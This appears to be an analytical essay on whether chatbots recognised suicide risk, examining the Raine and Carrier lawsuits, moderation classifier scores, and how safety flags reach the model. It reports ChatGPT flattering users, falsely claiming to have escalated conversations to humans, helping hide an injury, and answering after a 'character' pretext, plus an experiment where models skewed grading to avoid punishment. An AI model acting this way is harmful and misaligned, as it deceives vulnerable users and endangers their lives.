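Pressman thinks the alarm over "ChatGPT psychosis" is partly a moral panic. He says that with 122 million daily users, some people will inevitably have a first psychotic break around the time they start using ChatGPT. Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate this objection and mention that about 3% of people have a psychotic episode at some point in their lives, but they reply that John would be behaving badly even if his friends were especially vulnerable. This is a good answer because whether a chatbot cares about a risk is a separate question from whether it caused the illness.

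Pressman agrees that the flattery is real. He blames reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that pushes a model towards replies people rate highly. People like praise and usually rate replies straight away, so the training doesn't penalize advice that pleases someone today but alienates his friends next month. This needn't conflict with Yudkowsky and Soares's view, since such training is one way to produce a model that gives harm little weight.

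But Pressman thinks other training methods, such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model on feedback guided by written principles, could fix the problem. A commenter objected that OpenAI already used a similar method and still had the problem. Others replied that, as far as they knew, OpenAI had applied it only to its o-series reasoning models, not to GPT-4o, its most sycophantic model. If they are right, GPT-4o's persistent flattery is weaker evidence that training can't solve the problem.

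Barnett also disagrees with MIRI about what GPT-4's behaviour shows. His 2023 post argues that GPT-4 not only answers moral questions well but also, in practice, does what people intend when they give it instructions. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* he accepts that GPT-4 might merely understand human morality without caring about it, but he finds it more plausible that the good behaviour a model learns in training carries over to new situations, much as we would expect with a person. MIRI usually replies that nobody doubted an AI could learn what humans value, and that "the hard bit is in making it care", as Soares put it in a passage Barnett quotes.

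The psychosis cases are awkward for Barnett because the models' good behaviour didn't carry over to them. According to Pressman's timeline, in June 2025 Yudkowsky called one such case proof that language models are not "aligned by default". That claim is weaker than saying they don't care, and the evidence supports it better. Barnett relies mainly on how models usually behave, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a benign average shouldn't reassure anyone if the worst behaviour is this bad. But a chatbot that responds well to danger in short conversations and badly in long ones seems to give weight to the risk in some contexts and not in others, so neither "it cares" nor "it doesn't care" describes it well.

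Reviewers of the book have mostly argued about superintelligence. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, mentions only in passing that chatbots occasionally encourage delusions or suicidal thoughts. He doubts that the book establishes how hard it would be to align a superintelligence's goals with ours. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objects that the book never shows why a capable AI must come to want anything. If chatbots want nothing, they don't care about psychosis only in the sense that they don't care about anything.

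When Changing Lanes reposted the review, it added some evidence against its own position. In an experiment that Anthropic reported, models graded transcripts after being told that a negative judgment would lead to "punishment" for the transcript's author. They gave positive judgments about 74% of the time. When they were told that positive judgments would lead to punishment, the figure fell to 3%. The models tended to give the judgment that avoided punishment, apparently at the expense of accurate grading, which is what we would expect from a model that cares in the sense of giving harm some weight. But this was a single task, and the experimenters stated the harm outright, so the models didn't have to recognise it.

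## Evidence from moderation flags

The Raines' complaint includes a moderation classifier's scores for Adam's conversations. According to Edelson PC, the system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored over 50% and 23 over 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The last photograph Adam uploaded, on the day he died, scored 0%.

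Subtraction gives the rest of the distribution, assuming that the 181 include the 23:

| Self-harm score | Flagged messages | Share of the 377 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 23 | 6% |
| Over 50%, up to 90% | 158 | 42% |
| 50% or less | 196 | 52% |

More than half of the flagged messages (196 of 377) scored 50% or less, so the cut-off for flagging must have been somewhere below that. Edelson PC doesn't give the cut-off, so those 196 could include messages at 49% and messages at 5%. The firm also doesn't say whether all 377 messages were Adam's. A company can run a classifier over its chatbot's replies as well as its users' messages, so the count may include some of ChatGPT's replies.

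The rise in weekly flags fits a worsening crisis, but Adam's chats also rose between January and April, from a few dozen a day to more than 300. If a chat here means a message, two or three flags in about 250 messages a week and 20 flags in 2,100 are both roughly 1%. The flagged share of his messages may have hardly changed, and a classifier that flagged 1% of all messages would have produced the same rise, though 20 flagged messages a week are still more worrying than two.

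The press sheet *News Alert* seems to contradict this, since it puts the share of chats containing self-harm language at 17%. At 300 chats a day, that is about 350 a week, whereas the complaint cites "over 20" flags a week. The two documents are probably counting different things. The 17% might come from a word list, for example.

Some of the complaint's other figures are almost certainly word counts. Edelson PC writes that OpenAI's systems "tracked" 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. Anyone could get these numbers by searching the transcript, and they aren't detections. A search for "suicide" also finds the word in a history essay or in the name of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. If ChatGPT often directed Adam to seek help, as OpenAI claims, some of its 1,275 mentions may come from that advice. The same search would miss the invented user who gave away her dog, because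 she never used the word.

### Recorded at the time or calculated later

OpenAI's systems might have recorded the flags and scores while Adam was typing, or someone might have calculated them after his death by running his saved chats through OpenAI's Moderation API. The API is a free public service that scores text or images that software developers send in.

Edelson PC presents the figures as records. It writes that the classifier worked in "real time" and introduces the figures as an analysis of "what OpenAI's own systems recorded." But the firm doesn't date any of the scores, identify the version of the classifier or explain how it obtained the data.

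Several details suggest that the scores were calculated later. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, filed on August 26, 2025, already contains the same figures in the same words. OpenAI had not yet been required to hand over internal documents in the case, and the family's lawyers say the family found the conversations by searching Adam's devices. The lawyers also name the "Moderation API" as the source of the 0% score. A later run through the public tool seems the more likely explanation, though an exported chat history might conceivably have contained scores that OpenAI had stored.

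The complaint also includes evidence that a moderation score could not supply. Edelson PC write that OpenAI's "image recognition" correctly identified the cause of injuries in a photograph from March. ChatGPT commented on the mark in that photograph, so the lawyers may have drawn this finding from its reply.

Press coverage doesn't settle the question because it relies on the complaint. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's systems found the 377 messages, and *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quoted the figures as details of OpenAI's moderation activity. Adam's father went a little further in his Senate testimony that September, when he said Adam's messages were "flagged internally at OpenAI" (Raine, 2025). He is a plaintiff in the suit, and he offers no separate evidence for this in that passage.

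In the same passage, Raine cites Altman's estimate that 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves, and concludes that OpenAI knows who they are. Altman reached that estimate by taking a figure of about 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and assuming that about a tenth of those people used ChatGPT. He didn't use flags or need to identify any users.

No public source settles where the Raine figures came from, and what they can prove depends on their origin. If OpenAI's classifier recorded the scores at the time, part of the product registered signs of danger for months, which is enough to show system-level detection. If someone calculated them later, they show that OpenAI's public tool could have detected the danger, but not that a classifier was running at the time.

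A later calculation would still support the Raines' argument that a safer design was feasible, because it is hard to call detection infeasible when the company offers the tool for free. It would also change how to interpret the photograph's 0% score. If ChatGPT used a different classifier in April, that classifier might have scored the photograph much higher.

OpenAI could answer the question by producing its moderation log for the account, showing when each score was generated and by which version of the classifier. Outsiders could try running the same chats through the public tool to see whether they got 377, 181 and 23. An exact match would suggest that the lawyers had used the public tool too, but wouldn't prove it, because ChatGPT might have used the same classifier.

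### How a classifier learns what counts as self-harm

OpenAI researchers described an early version of the company's classifier in a 2022 paper, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. They wrote category definitions for the labellers and built the classifier from a small model of the same kind as those that write chatbot replies. They replaced the part that predicts the next word with outputs that score each category.

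Harmful messages are rare in ordinary traffic, so a random sample contains few harmful examples for training a classifier. The researchers used the partly trained classifier's scores to choose which real messages people should label next, favouring those with high or uncertain scores. They also searched for phrases that the classifier had wrongly learned to treat as harmful in themselves. This error is common in classifiers because a word that usually appears in harmful examples can raise the score of a harmless sentence.

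The definitions determine what the classifier flags. OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines, which Edelson PC reproduce, describe self-harm as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm", including suicide and eating disorders. OpenAI wrote this definition to decide what material its products should allow, not to find people in danger. It therefore includes a poem that glorifies suicide, even if its author is safe, and may exclude a quiet goodbye from someone in danger.

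OpenAI's API documentation has since divided self-harm into three categories: self-harm content in general, statements by people who say they are harming themselves or plan to (labelled "intent"), and instructions and encouragement. The intent category is closest to what the Raines need to show. But Edelson PC reports only one total, so the 377 could contain any mixture of statements of intent, requests for information and general discussion.

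### What a score measures

A score of 62% is roughly the classifier's estimate of the chance that a message belongs in the category. When OpenAI released a new moderation model in September 2024, it said that the scores now reflected such probabilities more accurately. (The documentation for earlier models had warned developers not to interpret them as probabilities at all.)

If the scores were perfectly calibrated, 62% of the messages scoring 62% would belong in the category. The 23 highest-scoring messages would each count as between 0.9 and 1 of a true case, the next 158 as between 0.5 and 0.9, and the remaining 196 as between 0 and 0.5. The total would be between 100 and 263 true cases among the 377 flags.

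The number for Adam was probably near the top of that range or above it. The classifier may have scored each message as if an average user had sent it, but an ambiguous remark is much more likely to be serious when the sender described a suicide attempt the week before.

A clinician assessing risk estimates how likely a person is to attempt suicide within some period, based on past attempts, circumstances and answers to further questions. Researchers can check these estimates against what happened to the patients. The moderation classifier learned from labellers who judged pieces of text, usually without knowing what became of the writers. It gives the same sentence the same score whether a novelist or a suicidal teenager submits it.

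The score doesn't measure what the generating model recognized either, although the two models are related. OpenAI built its 2024 moderation model on GPT-4o, the same model that was writing Adam's replies. The classifier probably relies on much of what GPT-4o had already learned about language, so its ability to detect messages about self-harm is decent evidence that GPT-4o could detect them too. This doesn't establish that GPT-4o did so in a particular conversation. OpenAI had retrained the classifier for a different job, and it may have received a single message, whereas the chatbot received that message at the end of a long conversation.

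Flags and recognition also tend to go together because both depend on the words of the message. If a user writes that he is going to kill himself tonight, we would expect a classifier to flag the message and a capable language model to represent the danger. But we expect the model to represent the danger because we have read the message, so the flag adds hardly any evidence that it does. A flag is more informative when the message is ambiguous, because it shows that the classifier found a warning sign. However, the classifier and the model are also most likely to differ on ambiguous messages.

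### Why most flags could be false alarms

Edelson PC writes that, according to OpenAI's documentation, the Moderation API can detect self-harm content with "up to 99.8% accuracy." Even if that figure is correct, most of the API's self-harm flags could be wrong.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Out of a million messages, that is 500. Let us take 99.8% to mean both that the classifier flags 99.8% of messages with such signs and that it correctly passes over 99.8% of the others. It then flags 499 of the 500, but also 0.2% of the remaining 999,500, which is 1,999 false alarms. The share of flags that are true is

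499 / (499 + 1,999) ≈ 20%.

Four out of five flags are wrong because ordinary messages outnumber those that should be flagged by about 2,000 to 1. Accuracy is a misleading measure here because a program that never flagged anything would classify about 99.95% of messages correctly, which is higher than 99.8%, while missing every suicidal user.

A company would therefore have good reason not to call the police over a single flag. At these rates, a billion messages would produce about two million false alarms. OpenAI could reduce them by raising the cut-off, but it would then miss more people in danger.

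Repeated flags on one account are much stronger evidence than a single flag. If a user sent 2,100 messages a week, as Adam roughly did in April, but wrote nothing about suicide, a classifier with a 0.2% false alarm rate would flag about four of those messages. If its mistakes were independent, the chance of 20 or more false alarms in a week would be well under one in a million.

This calculation is sensitive to the false alarm rate. At 1%, the same harmless user would get 21 flags a week, about as many as the complaint reports for Adam. The 99.8% figure doesn't rule this out, because the rule behind his flags evidently had a low cut-off, and lowering a cut-off raises the false alarm rate. Adam's messages, as the complaint quotes them, leave no doubt that he was in danger. To infer this from the weekly counts alone, somebody would have needed to know how often the classifier flagged other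 heavy users.

False flags on one user's messages aren't independent, either. A crime writer or a nurse on a psychiatric ward might be flagged every day for the same innocent reason. Twenty flags make chance errors unlikely but don't rule out an innocent explanation, so it would be sensible for someone to read the messages. In Adam's case, a reviewer could have ruled out a crime novel within a few minutes.

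### Missed danger and the Carrier case

The final photograph shows how a classifier can miss something that the user's history makes obvious. The picture was of an object, with no person or injury, so a program that received only the picture might have found nothing wrong with it. Edelson PC points out that "the system" had months of context by then. That is true of the product as a whole, but a classifier that scores one image at a time doesn't have that context. The 0% score is therefore not evidence that the generating model also missed the danger.

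OpenAI has acknowledged similar misses. In *Helping people when they need it most*, a statement published the day the Raines sued, it said that its systems had failed to block some content they should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe the content was, and that it was adjusting its thresholds. OpenAI didn't say how often this happened. But if its classifier tends to err in this direction, a low score is weak evidence that a user was safe.

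A more recent lawsuit relies on OpenAI's alleged failure to intervene. Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide on July 2, 2025. Her mother, Kristie Carrier, sued OpenAI in June 2026. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Alice expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times between January 2024 and July 2025. It also alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scores every message in real time and compares the scores with set thresholds, yet never blocked or ended any of Alice's conversations, and that nobody at OpenAI alerted her family or a crisis service.

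Hamit (2026) reported that OpenAI called the case "heartbreaking" and noted that Alice had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. The company also said that it trains its models to direct people who say they intend to harm themselves to real-world support.

News reports differ on how many times Alice raised suicide. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* gives about 41, while KSL's *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, a Reuters story, gives more than a dozen. The lawyers don't explain how they counted. If they read the chats and marked each disclosure, their 41 can't be compared with the 377 in the Raine case, which came from a classifier.

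Hamit describes the conversations as "unflagged", which could mean that a classifier did not flag them or that they were not flagged for human review. Carrier's lawyers allege that OpenAI's product failed to flag messages for human review. They give no classifier scores, so the classifier may have flagged Alice's messages without anything further happening.

It seems quite likely that the classifier caught at least one of Alice's 41 disclosures, if it ran as described. Suppose it caught only one in five, independently of one another. The chance of missing all 41 would be 0.8⁴¹, or about one in 10,000. The mistakes would not be independent, since the same person wrote every message, but some of her statements were as plain as telling ChatGPT that she wanted to die. Carrier may therefore have no flags even though the system detected some of the disclosures, whereas the Raines have flags that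 may not date from the time of the conversations.

We also can't infer much about the generating model from the missing flags. The Carrier complaint itself contains replies that were appropriate to the danger. In March 2024, before GPT-4o was released, Alice asked ChatGPT how to deal with suicidal thoughts, and it told her to talk to someone she trusted, call a helpline, consider therapy and make a safety plan. The day before she died, GPT-4o gave her a crisis number, told her to reach out to someone and said it would not help her die. Unless another part of the product supplied these lines, it is hard to see how the model could have written them without representing the risk in some way.

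The lawyers say that in the same period GPT-4o agreed with Alice's criticisms of crisis lines and repeatedly invited her to keep talking. They also object to "Trying Again Together", the title the product automatically gave to a chat about another attempt. The software could have produced that title whether it missed the danger or registered it and summarised it in a friendly tone.

Carrier's lawyers make two claims about recognition that seem to conflict. They write that OpenAI's systems "heard Alice begging for help over and over again", but they also list among the design defects conflicting instructions that "suppressed or prevented recognition of suicide planning." Lawyers often plead alternatives, and both claims could be true of different parts of the product. But if the instructions did prevent the generating model from recognising that Alice was planning her death, the model can't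 have been indifferent to the plan.

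## Evidence on whether detection reaches the model

A moderation flag can change what happens to a user without changing the generating model's input. The flag can inform a reply only if some information about it enters the model's context before the model starts writing. Companies also use flags in several other ways, most of which don't involve the model.

| What the product does with a flag | What the generating model receives |
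|---|---|
| Logs it | Nothing |
| Blocks the reply | Nothing at the time, but perhaps the substitute text later |
| Shows the user a banner | Nothing, unless the user mentions the banner |
| Hands the conversation to another model | The first model receives nothing; the second receives the conversation, but not necessarily the reason for the handover |
| Inserts a warning into the context | The warning |
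| Sends the conversation to human reviewers | Nothing, unless a reviewer's decision changes the context |

If the classifier scores a message while the model is already answering it, an inserted warning comes too late to affect that reply, though it could still affect the next one.

### Blocks and banners

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, compares what six developers had published about their safeguards by February 2026. It reports that when Google's system classifies a prompt as very likely to concern self-harm, the Gemini chatbot shows crisis resources and doesn't continue the conversation. The primer attributes this behavior to "the model", but it also lists safety filtering among Google's measures, so the behavior may come from a separate filter.

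Suppose such a filter replaces a reply with a helpline number, and the user then writes, "Fine. What should I watch tonight?" If the helpline message stays in the conversation history, the model receives it with the new question and has a strong hint that something was wrong. If the product only displayed the message on the screen, the model has only the user's own words as evidence.

Meta offers Llama Guard, a separate model that classifies text into categories including suicide and self-harm. Developers who build on Meta's models decide whether to use it to block replies. The same generating model could therefore receive a warning in one app but not in another.

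In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described a small classifier that scans active conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer service, for signs of suicidal thoughts. When the classifier flags a conversation, a banner directs the user to a helpline or a trained person to chat with. Anthropic doesn't say that Claude receives the flag or any notice of the banner.

In its protocol on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic lists training Claude to detect distress as a separate measure from the automated systems that trigger the banner. The company therefore seems to expect the model to notice the danger independently. If the automated systems detect distress that Claude misses, a banner could appear above a careless reply.

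If Claude received only the flag "self-harm classifier triggered", it would still have to work out from the conversation whether the user was in danger. The banner can also appear when someone asks how to help a suicidal friend or discusses a novel about suicide, because Anthropic designed it to offer resources in those cases too.

### Handing the conversation to another model

In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would send some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The reasoning model can read the earlier messages and may recognise a danger that the first model missed. But the software can switch models without giving either model the reason.

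A model that takes over a conversation may not be told that a switch has happened. Anthropic routes queries to Claude Fable 5 on some sensitive topics, such as cybersecurity, to Claude Opus 5 instead. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the text Anthropic places at the start of conversations with Opus 5, explains this routing and notes that the user may have chosen Fable and been redirected. Opus 5 receives the same notice when the user chose Opus 5, so it can't tell from the notice whether the current conversation was redirected. This example isn't about self-harm, but a router that detects distress could leave its second model with the same uncertainty.

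Routing also makes transcripts harder to interpret. If a chatbot is careless for fifty messages and then urges the user to call someone, the same model may have recognised the danger late, or a different model may have written the last reply. In the second case, the good reply isn't evidence that the first model recognised the danger.

### Warnings in the context

Anthropic has a channel that carries information from classifiers to the model. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) includes the April instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, which describe reminders the company may send when a message "has triggered a classifier" or some other condition applies. The instructions list six: an image reminder, a cyber warning, a system warning, an ethics reminder, an intellectual property reminder and a long conversation reminder. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which contains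 the September instructions, lists the same six, as do the November instructions for Opus 5.

None of the names refers to suicide or self-harm. The ethics reminder or the system warning might cover them, but we can't tell because Anthropic gives little more than the names. It explains only the long conversation reminder, which is added to the end of a user's message to help Claude keep following its instructions. The instructions on user wellbeing are detailed but don't mention the crisis banner. So some of Anthropic's classifiers can reach the model, but we don't know whether the self-harm classifier is one of them.

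Users can type text that imitates an inserted warning. Anthropic tells Claude to be cautious about such text, especially when it encourages Claude to act against its values, and says that genuine reminders never loosen Claude's restrictions. A fake warning that a user is suicidal would probably do little harm, so a company could reasonably train its model to take suicide warnings seriously.

There is some evidence that text in a model's context can improve its replies about suicide. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in 2026, it reported that the models' responses in discussions of suicide and self-harm had got worse in some respects, and that changes to Claude.ai's standing instructions largely dealt with this and some child safety problems. Those instructions are general guidance and contain no information about a particular user, but if they can change the replies, a warning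 about the person writing might well change them too.

OpenAI's main approach in 2025 was to improve the model itself through training, which doesn't require a classifier to send the model a message. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that OpenAI taught ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress better, and that replies falling short of the company's standards dropped by 65–80%.

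In May 2026 OpenAI introduced a design that passes safety information to the model that writes the replies. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about worrying things a user wrote earlier. A separate model writes these notes, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use them in its replies. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

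Suppose that on Monday a user describes a plan to end her life, and on Thursday she opens a new conversation and asks how to close her bank account. OpenAI points out that the later conversation may look harmless without the earlier context. A summary of Monday's messages would give the model a reason to ask how she is.

OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to be difficult. It says that safe replies by GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% when the signs of suicide or self-harm risk were spread across several conversations, and by 50% in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm. If these figures mean that safe replies became 1.39 and 1.5 times as common, the earlier rates were at most 72% and 67%, because the new rates can't exceed 100%. OpenAI doesn't give the rates themselves, so it's unclear how many failures remain.

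We can't credit all of the improvement to the summaries. OpenAI changed the model's training at the same time, and the summaries were meant mainly to carry information between conversations, so they may have contributed little to the 50%. To isolate their effect, we would need to give the same model the same risky conversation with and without a summary. OpenAI reports a similar comparison for everyday chats and found that users had no meaningful preference between the two sets of replies. For risky conversations, it reports only the overall gains.

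Graders gave the summaries an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, over more than 4,000 evaluations. Some summaries evidently contained mistakes, and a mistake by the detector could lead the generating model to treat a safe user as suicidal.

Summaries like these would change what we can infer from a bad reply. If the model gives cheerful instructions for closing the account and nothing in its context mentioned Monday, it may simply have lacked the information. Missing information can't explain the same reply if the context included a summary of Monday, though the summary's presence wouldn't by itself show that the model recognized the risk or used the information. Some experiments similarly state the risk information outright in the context.

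### Human reviewers and the company

A flag can also go to a person. Anthropic says that if a user mentions being under 18, its classifiers flag this for review, and it disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. None of these steps requires sending anything to Claude, though Claude might still recognise that the user is a child because the user's statement is in the conversation.

Reviewers at OpenAI may refer a user to the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. According to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a 'dark and hopeless place'*, the company said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases, to protect users' privacy. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no developer that passed suicidal users directly to human support rather than giving them a number to call. They compare this with the "warm handoff" in healthcare, in which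 one provider personally connects a patient with the next.

Before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, a signal about the shooter's account had reached OpenAI. Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people there on February 10, 2026, and then took her own life. Infobae reports that OpenAI had closed her account in June 2025 for breaking its rules on violent content. The company didn't tell the police because it judged that the material did not show an imminent and credible risk. She later used ChatGPT through a second account. In April 2026, Altman published a letter regretting that nobody had alerted the authorities.

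OpenAI plainly knew something about this user, since it closed the account because of what it had found. But closing an account adds nothing to the context of the model generating the replies. A second account would presumably start with an empty history, so the model might have had no information about the first. The closure is therefore almost no evidence of what information the model had.

On December 3, 2026, a federal judge in California ordered that most of her conversations with ChatGPT enter the public record, apart from instructions for making weapons and one person's name. The judge noted that a central issue in the lawsuits is how ChatGPT responded to a user who identified herself as a minor and described mental health problems. The conversations could help show whether the model recognised the danger.

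In a suit against Google based on what Gemini wrote, the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, alleges that the chatbot drew his son into an elaborate delusion and coached him through suicide, according to the Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026). The allegation leaves open whether any Google classifier flagged the conversations and, if one did, where the flag was sent.

### What GPT-4o received

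There is little public evidence on whether detection results reached GPT-4o in the months before Adam Raine's death in April 2025. Edelson PC don't describe any way a moderation score entered GPT-4o's context. Their phrase "ran silently" suggests that the system only logged its results. But they use it to describe what happened behind the conversation, and Adam wouldn't have seen a warning inserted into the context either.

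OpenAI said in its statement that August that it used classifiers to block some content. This shows that classifiers affected what users saw, but not that the model received their results. OpenAI announced the safety summaries 13 months after Adam died, describing them as something it had developed to deal with missing context. That makes it less likely that GPT-4o had an equivalent in early 2025, though OpenAI could have used a simpler warning without announcing it.

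GPT-4o may also have received relevant information through ChatGPT's memory. According to Edelson PC, the memory held Adam's age and his statement that the chatbot was his "primary lifeline". If the product placed those notes in the model's context, GPT-4o had important facts about his vulnerability even without input from a moderation classifier.

The full text that OpenAI's software sent to GPT-4o before each reply would show whether a warning had been inserted. Without that text, someone with Adam's messages and their scores could look for indirect evidence by comparing replies on either side of the flagging cut-off. If a flag added a warning, messages scoring just above the cut-off should tend to get safer replies than nearly identical ones just below it. If replies only became more cautious gradually, as the messages became more alarming, the model was probably responding to the words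 alone.

This test would need enough messages near the cut-off, and 377 flags over several months may not supply them. It would also need the scores that the product used at the time, and the scores in the complaint may have been calculated later. Even an abrupt change could come from blocking or routing, so it wouldn't prove that GPT-4o had received a warning.

The Pulitzer Center reports that even members of the council advising OpenAI on wellbeing don't know how the company estimated that 560,000 users a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

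### False claims about escalation

Some chatbots have described safety measures that didn't exist. Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old in Texas, died by suicide in July 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT told him it was letting a human take over the conversation, but no human did. When he asked whether it could do that, it reportedly said that it couldn't, and that the message appeared automatically when a conversation became very serious.

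Allan Brooks had a similar experience with ChatGPT, which had fed his delusions. After another chatbot helped him recognise them, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI, and it told him that it had escalated the conversation for internal review. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the transcript and found that ChatGPT had no ability to do this, which OpenAI confirmed to him. Brooks is now a plaintiff too, and Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) names OpenAI and Altman as defendants.

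A chatbot usually takes an action by writing a structured request that other software carries out. The result then comes back into the context, so the model has a record of whether the action succeeded. If the chatbot has no function for escalating a conversation, writing "I have escalated this" does not escalate anything. The model is still likely to write it, because human support workers often do and nothing in the context contradicts it.

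This is the main reason to think the model couldn't see the safety pipeline. If its context had accurately described the available safeguards, or recorded what they had done, it would have been less likely to make up an account of them. Companies can reduce the problem by describing the safeguards to the model or telling it to say when it doesn't know. In its instructions for Opus 5, Anthropic writes that Claude's knowledge of the company's products is limited to what the instructions contain, and that it should say it doesn't know when asked other product questions.

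There are other explanations. Brooks wanted ChatGPT to report itself, and a model trained to please people might claim to have done so even if it had accurate information. In Shamblin's case, the promise might have been a fixed message from another part of the product, as ChatGPT's second answer implied. The model could then have been right that the message was automatic, and whoever wrote the message would have made the false promise.

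The false claims are also about ChatGPT sending information to a reviewer, whereas a flag would be information it received from a classifier. Its inability to contact a reviewer therefore doesn't rule out that it received such warnings. But because those claims were false, ChatGPT's statements about the pipeline can't be used as evidence that it did.

If the generating model wrote the promise to Shamblin that a trained person was taking over, the promise is better evidence that the model recognized the danger than that a flag reached it. A model would be unlikely to produce such a promise unless something in its activations marked the conversation as a crisis, but Shamblin's own words could have caused that without a flag.

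## Evidence from what the chatbot wrote

A chatbot's replies are better evidence of recognition than flags, because the generating model usually writes the replies itself. The model needs something in its activations that makes the words likely when it generates a reply saying that a user sounds suicidal.

### What ChatGPT wrote to Adam Raine

On March 10, 2025, a month before he died, Adam asked ChatGPT whether it would consider him suicidal. According to Edelson PC, ChatGPT answered that what he described "falls into suicidal ideation". He also told it that he had often prepared to end his life but had never gone through with it. ChatGPT called this "active suicidal ideation" and said the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to.

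Adam asked for an assessment, so the model may have applied knowledge it wouldn't have used unprompted. But he didn't ask anything when he mentioned the preparations, and ChatGPT's description still became more serious as the facts did. If the transcript is accurate, it is hard to see how the model could have written this without representing the risk.

The best-known line comes from their last conversation, on April 11. After Adam explained what the object in his final photograph was for, ChatGPT wrote, "I know what you're asking, and I won't look away from it." Edelson PC says that this "explicitly acknowledged understanding". The line alone is weak evidence, since a chatbot could write it about almost any awkward question. The rest of the reply is stronger evidence because it mentioned the August date on which Adam had said he would die. The model is very unlikely to have produced that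 date by chance, so it must have been in the model's context, either from the conversation or from a saved memory.

The date also raises doubt about whether the model recognised how soon Adam might die. August was almost four months away, and Adam died within hours. The day before, ChatGPT had offered to help him write to his parents "before August". The model may have represented that Adam planned to die without representing the most urgent part of the danger, that he might do it that night. That would be a poor excuse for its replies, since a plan with a date is a grave warning sign and Adam had written in March that he would do it "tonight".

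Edelson PC reads too much into another reply. In March, after answering a question about methods, ChatGPT offered to help if the question was for a piece of writing and added that if Adam was asking for personal reasons, "I'm here for that too." The firm says this shows ChatGPT understood that he was *likely* asking for personal reasons. The reply suggests only that the model represented this as a possibility.

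Adam then asked for more detail, and ChatGPT responded with crisis resources. He said he was building a character, and it thanked him for clarifying and answered the question. If the model believed him, it lowered its estimate of the danger, and its answer was a failure to recognize the risk. If its activations still represented him as in danger, the excuse changed only its answer, which is closer to indifference. Edelson PC also alleges that OpenAI's rules required the model to "assume best intentions" and forbade it to ask users what they intended. If so, the rules might explain the answer regardless of what the model had registered.

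### When the score and the reply disagree

Some patients with brain damage understand speech but struggle to produce it, while others speak fluently but understand little. Neuropsychologists look for this pattern, called a double dissociation, because it suggests that the two abilities depend on partly separate processes. Either kind of patient alone might only show that one ability is more fragile than the other.

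According to the Raine complaint, the moderation classifier scored Adam's last photograph at 0%, but ChatGPT's reply correctly identified what it showed. The classifier flagged other messages, and ChatGPT continued the conversation.

| | The reply responds to the danger | The reply carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **Flag or high score** | Both outputs reflect the danger | The alleged pattern for many of the 377 flags |
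| **No flag or low score** | Closest case: the last photograph | Both missed the danger, or there was none |

The classifier's scores and ChatGPT's replies are not reliable guides to each other. The photograph scored lower than it should have if the classifier simply reflected what the generating model had registered. ChatGPT also didn't change course after the flags, so they did not control its replies.

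The classifier and the generating model may have differed here only because the classifier received the image without Adam's messages. Besides, ChatGPT at first treated the photograph as a technical matter, and it wrote "I know what you're asking" only after Adam had stated his purpose. The classifier may well have scored that statement much higher than the picture.

The evidence that the classifier registered dangers the model missed is weaker. A reply that carries on doesn't prove that the model missed the danger, since it may have recognised the danger and carried on anyway. Edelson PC also doesn't say which messages the classifier flagged, so we can't match the flags to the replies. The complaint therefore suggests that scores and *replies* can disagree in both directions. It gives an example of the model registering something that the classifier missed, but no clear example of the reverse.

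### From a sentence to a state

A specific description of a user's state should count for more than a warm phrase as evidence that the model recognized the user as suicidal. Some invented rates show why. Suppose a model writes "I see you" in half of its replies to users it has registered as suicidal and in a quarter of its replies to users it has registered as merely sad. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the model had registered a user as suicidal should raise that to only 67% after reading the phrase. If the model writes "active suicidal ideation" in 20% of its replies to the first group but only 0.2% of its replies to the second, reading that phrase should raise the same 50% to 99%.

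ChatGPT wrote Adam many warm sentences, such as "I saw it. I see you," after he said his mother hadn't noticed an injury he tried to show her. A person who said this would be reporting an experience, but a language model may produce it because people often say such things to someone who feels invisible. The surrounding reply shows that the model was using what Adam had told it about the injury and his mother, but "I see you" adds little evidence of what the model understood.

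A reply that names a risk is also some evidence that the chatbot used the information, because the information evidently influenced its words. But it might influence the wording without influencing the decision about what to help with. Earlier in the same exchange, Adam had told ChatGPT that he had just attempted suicide again, and it replied that it was sorry and that his pain was valid. When he then sent a photograph of the injury and asked whether anyone would notice, it treated the injury as a problem of appearance and advised him on covering it up.

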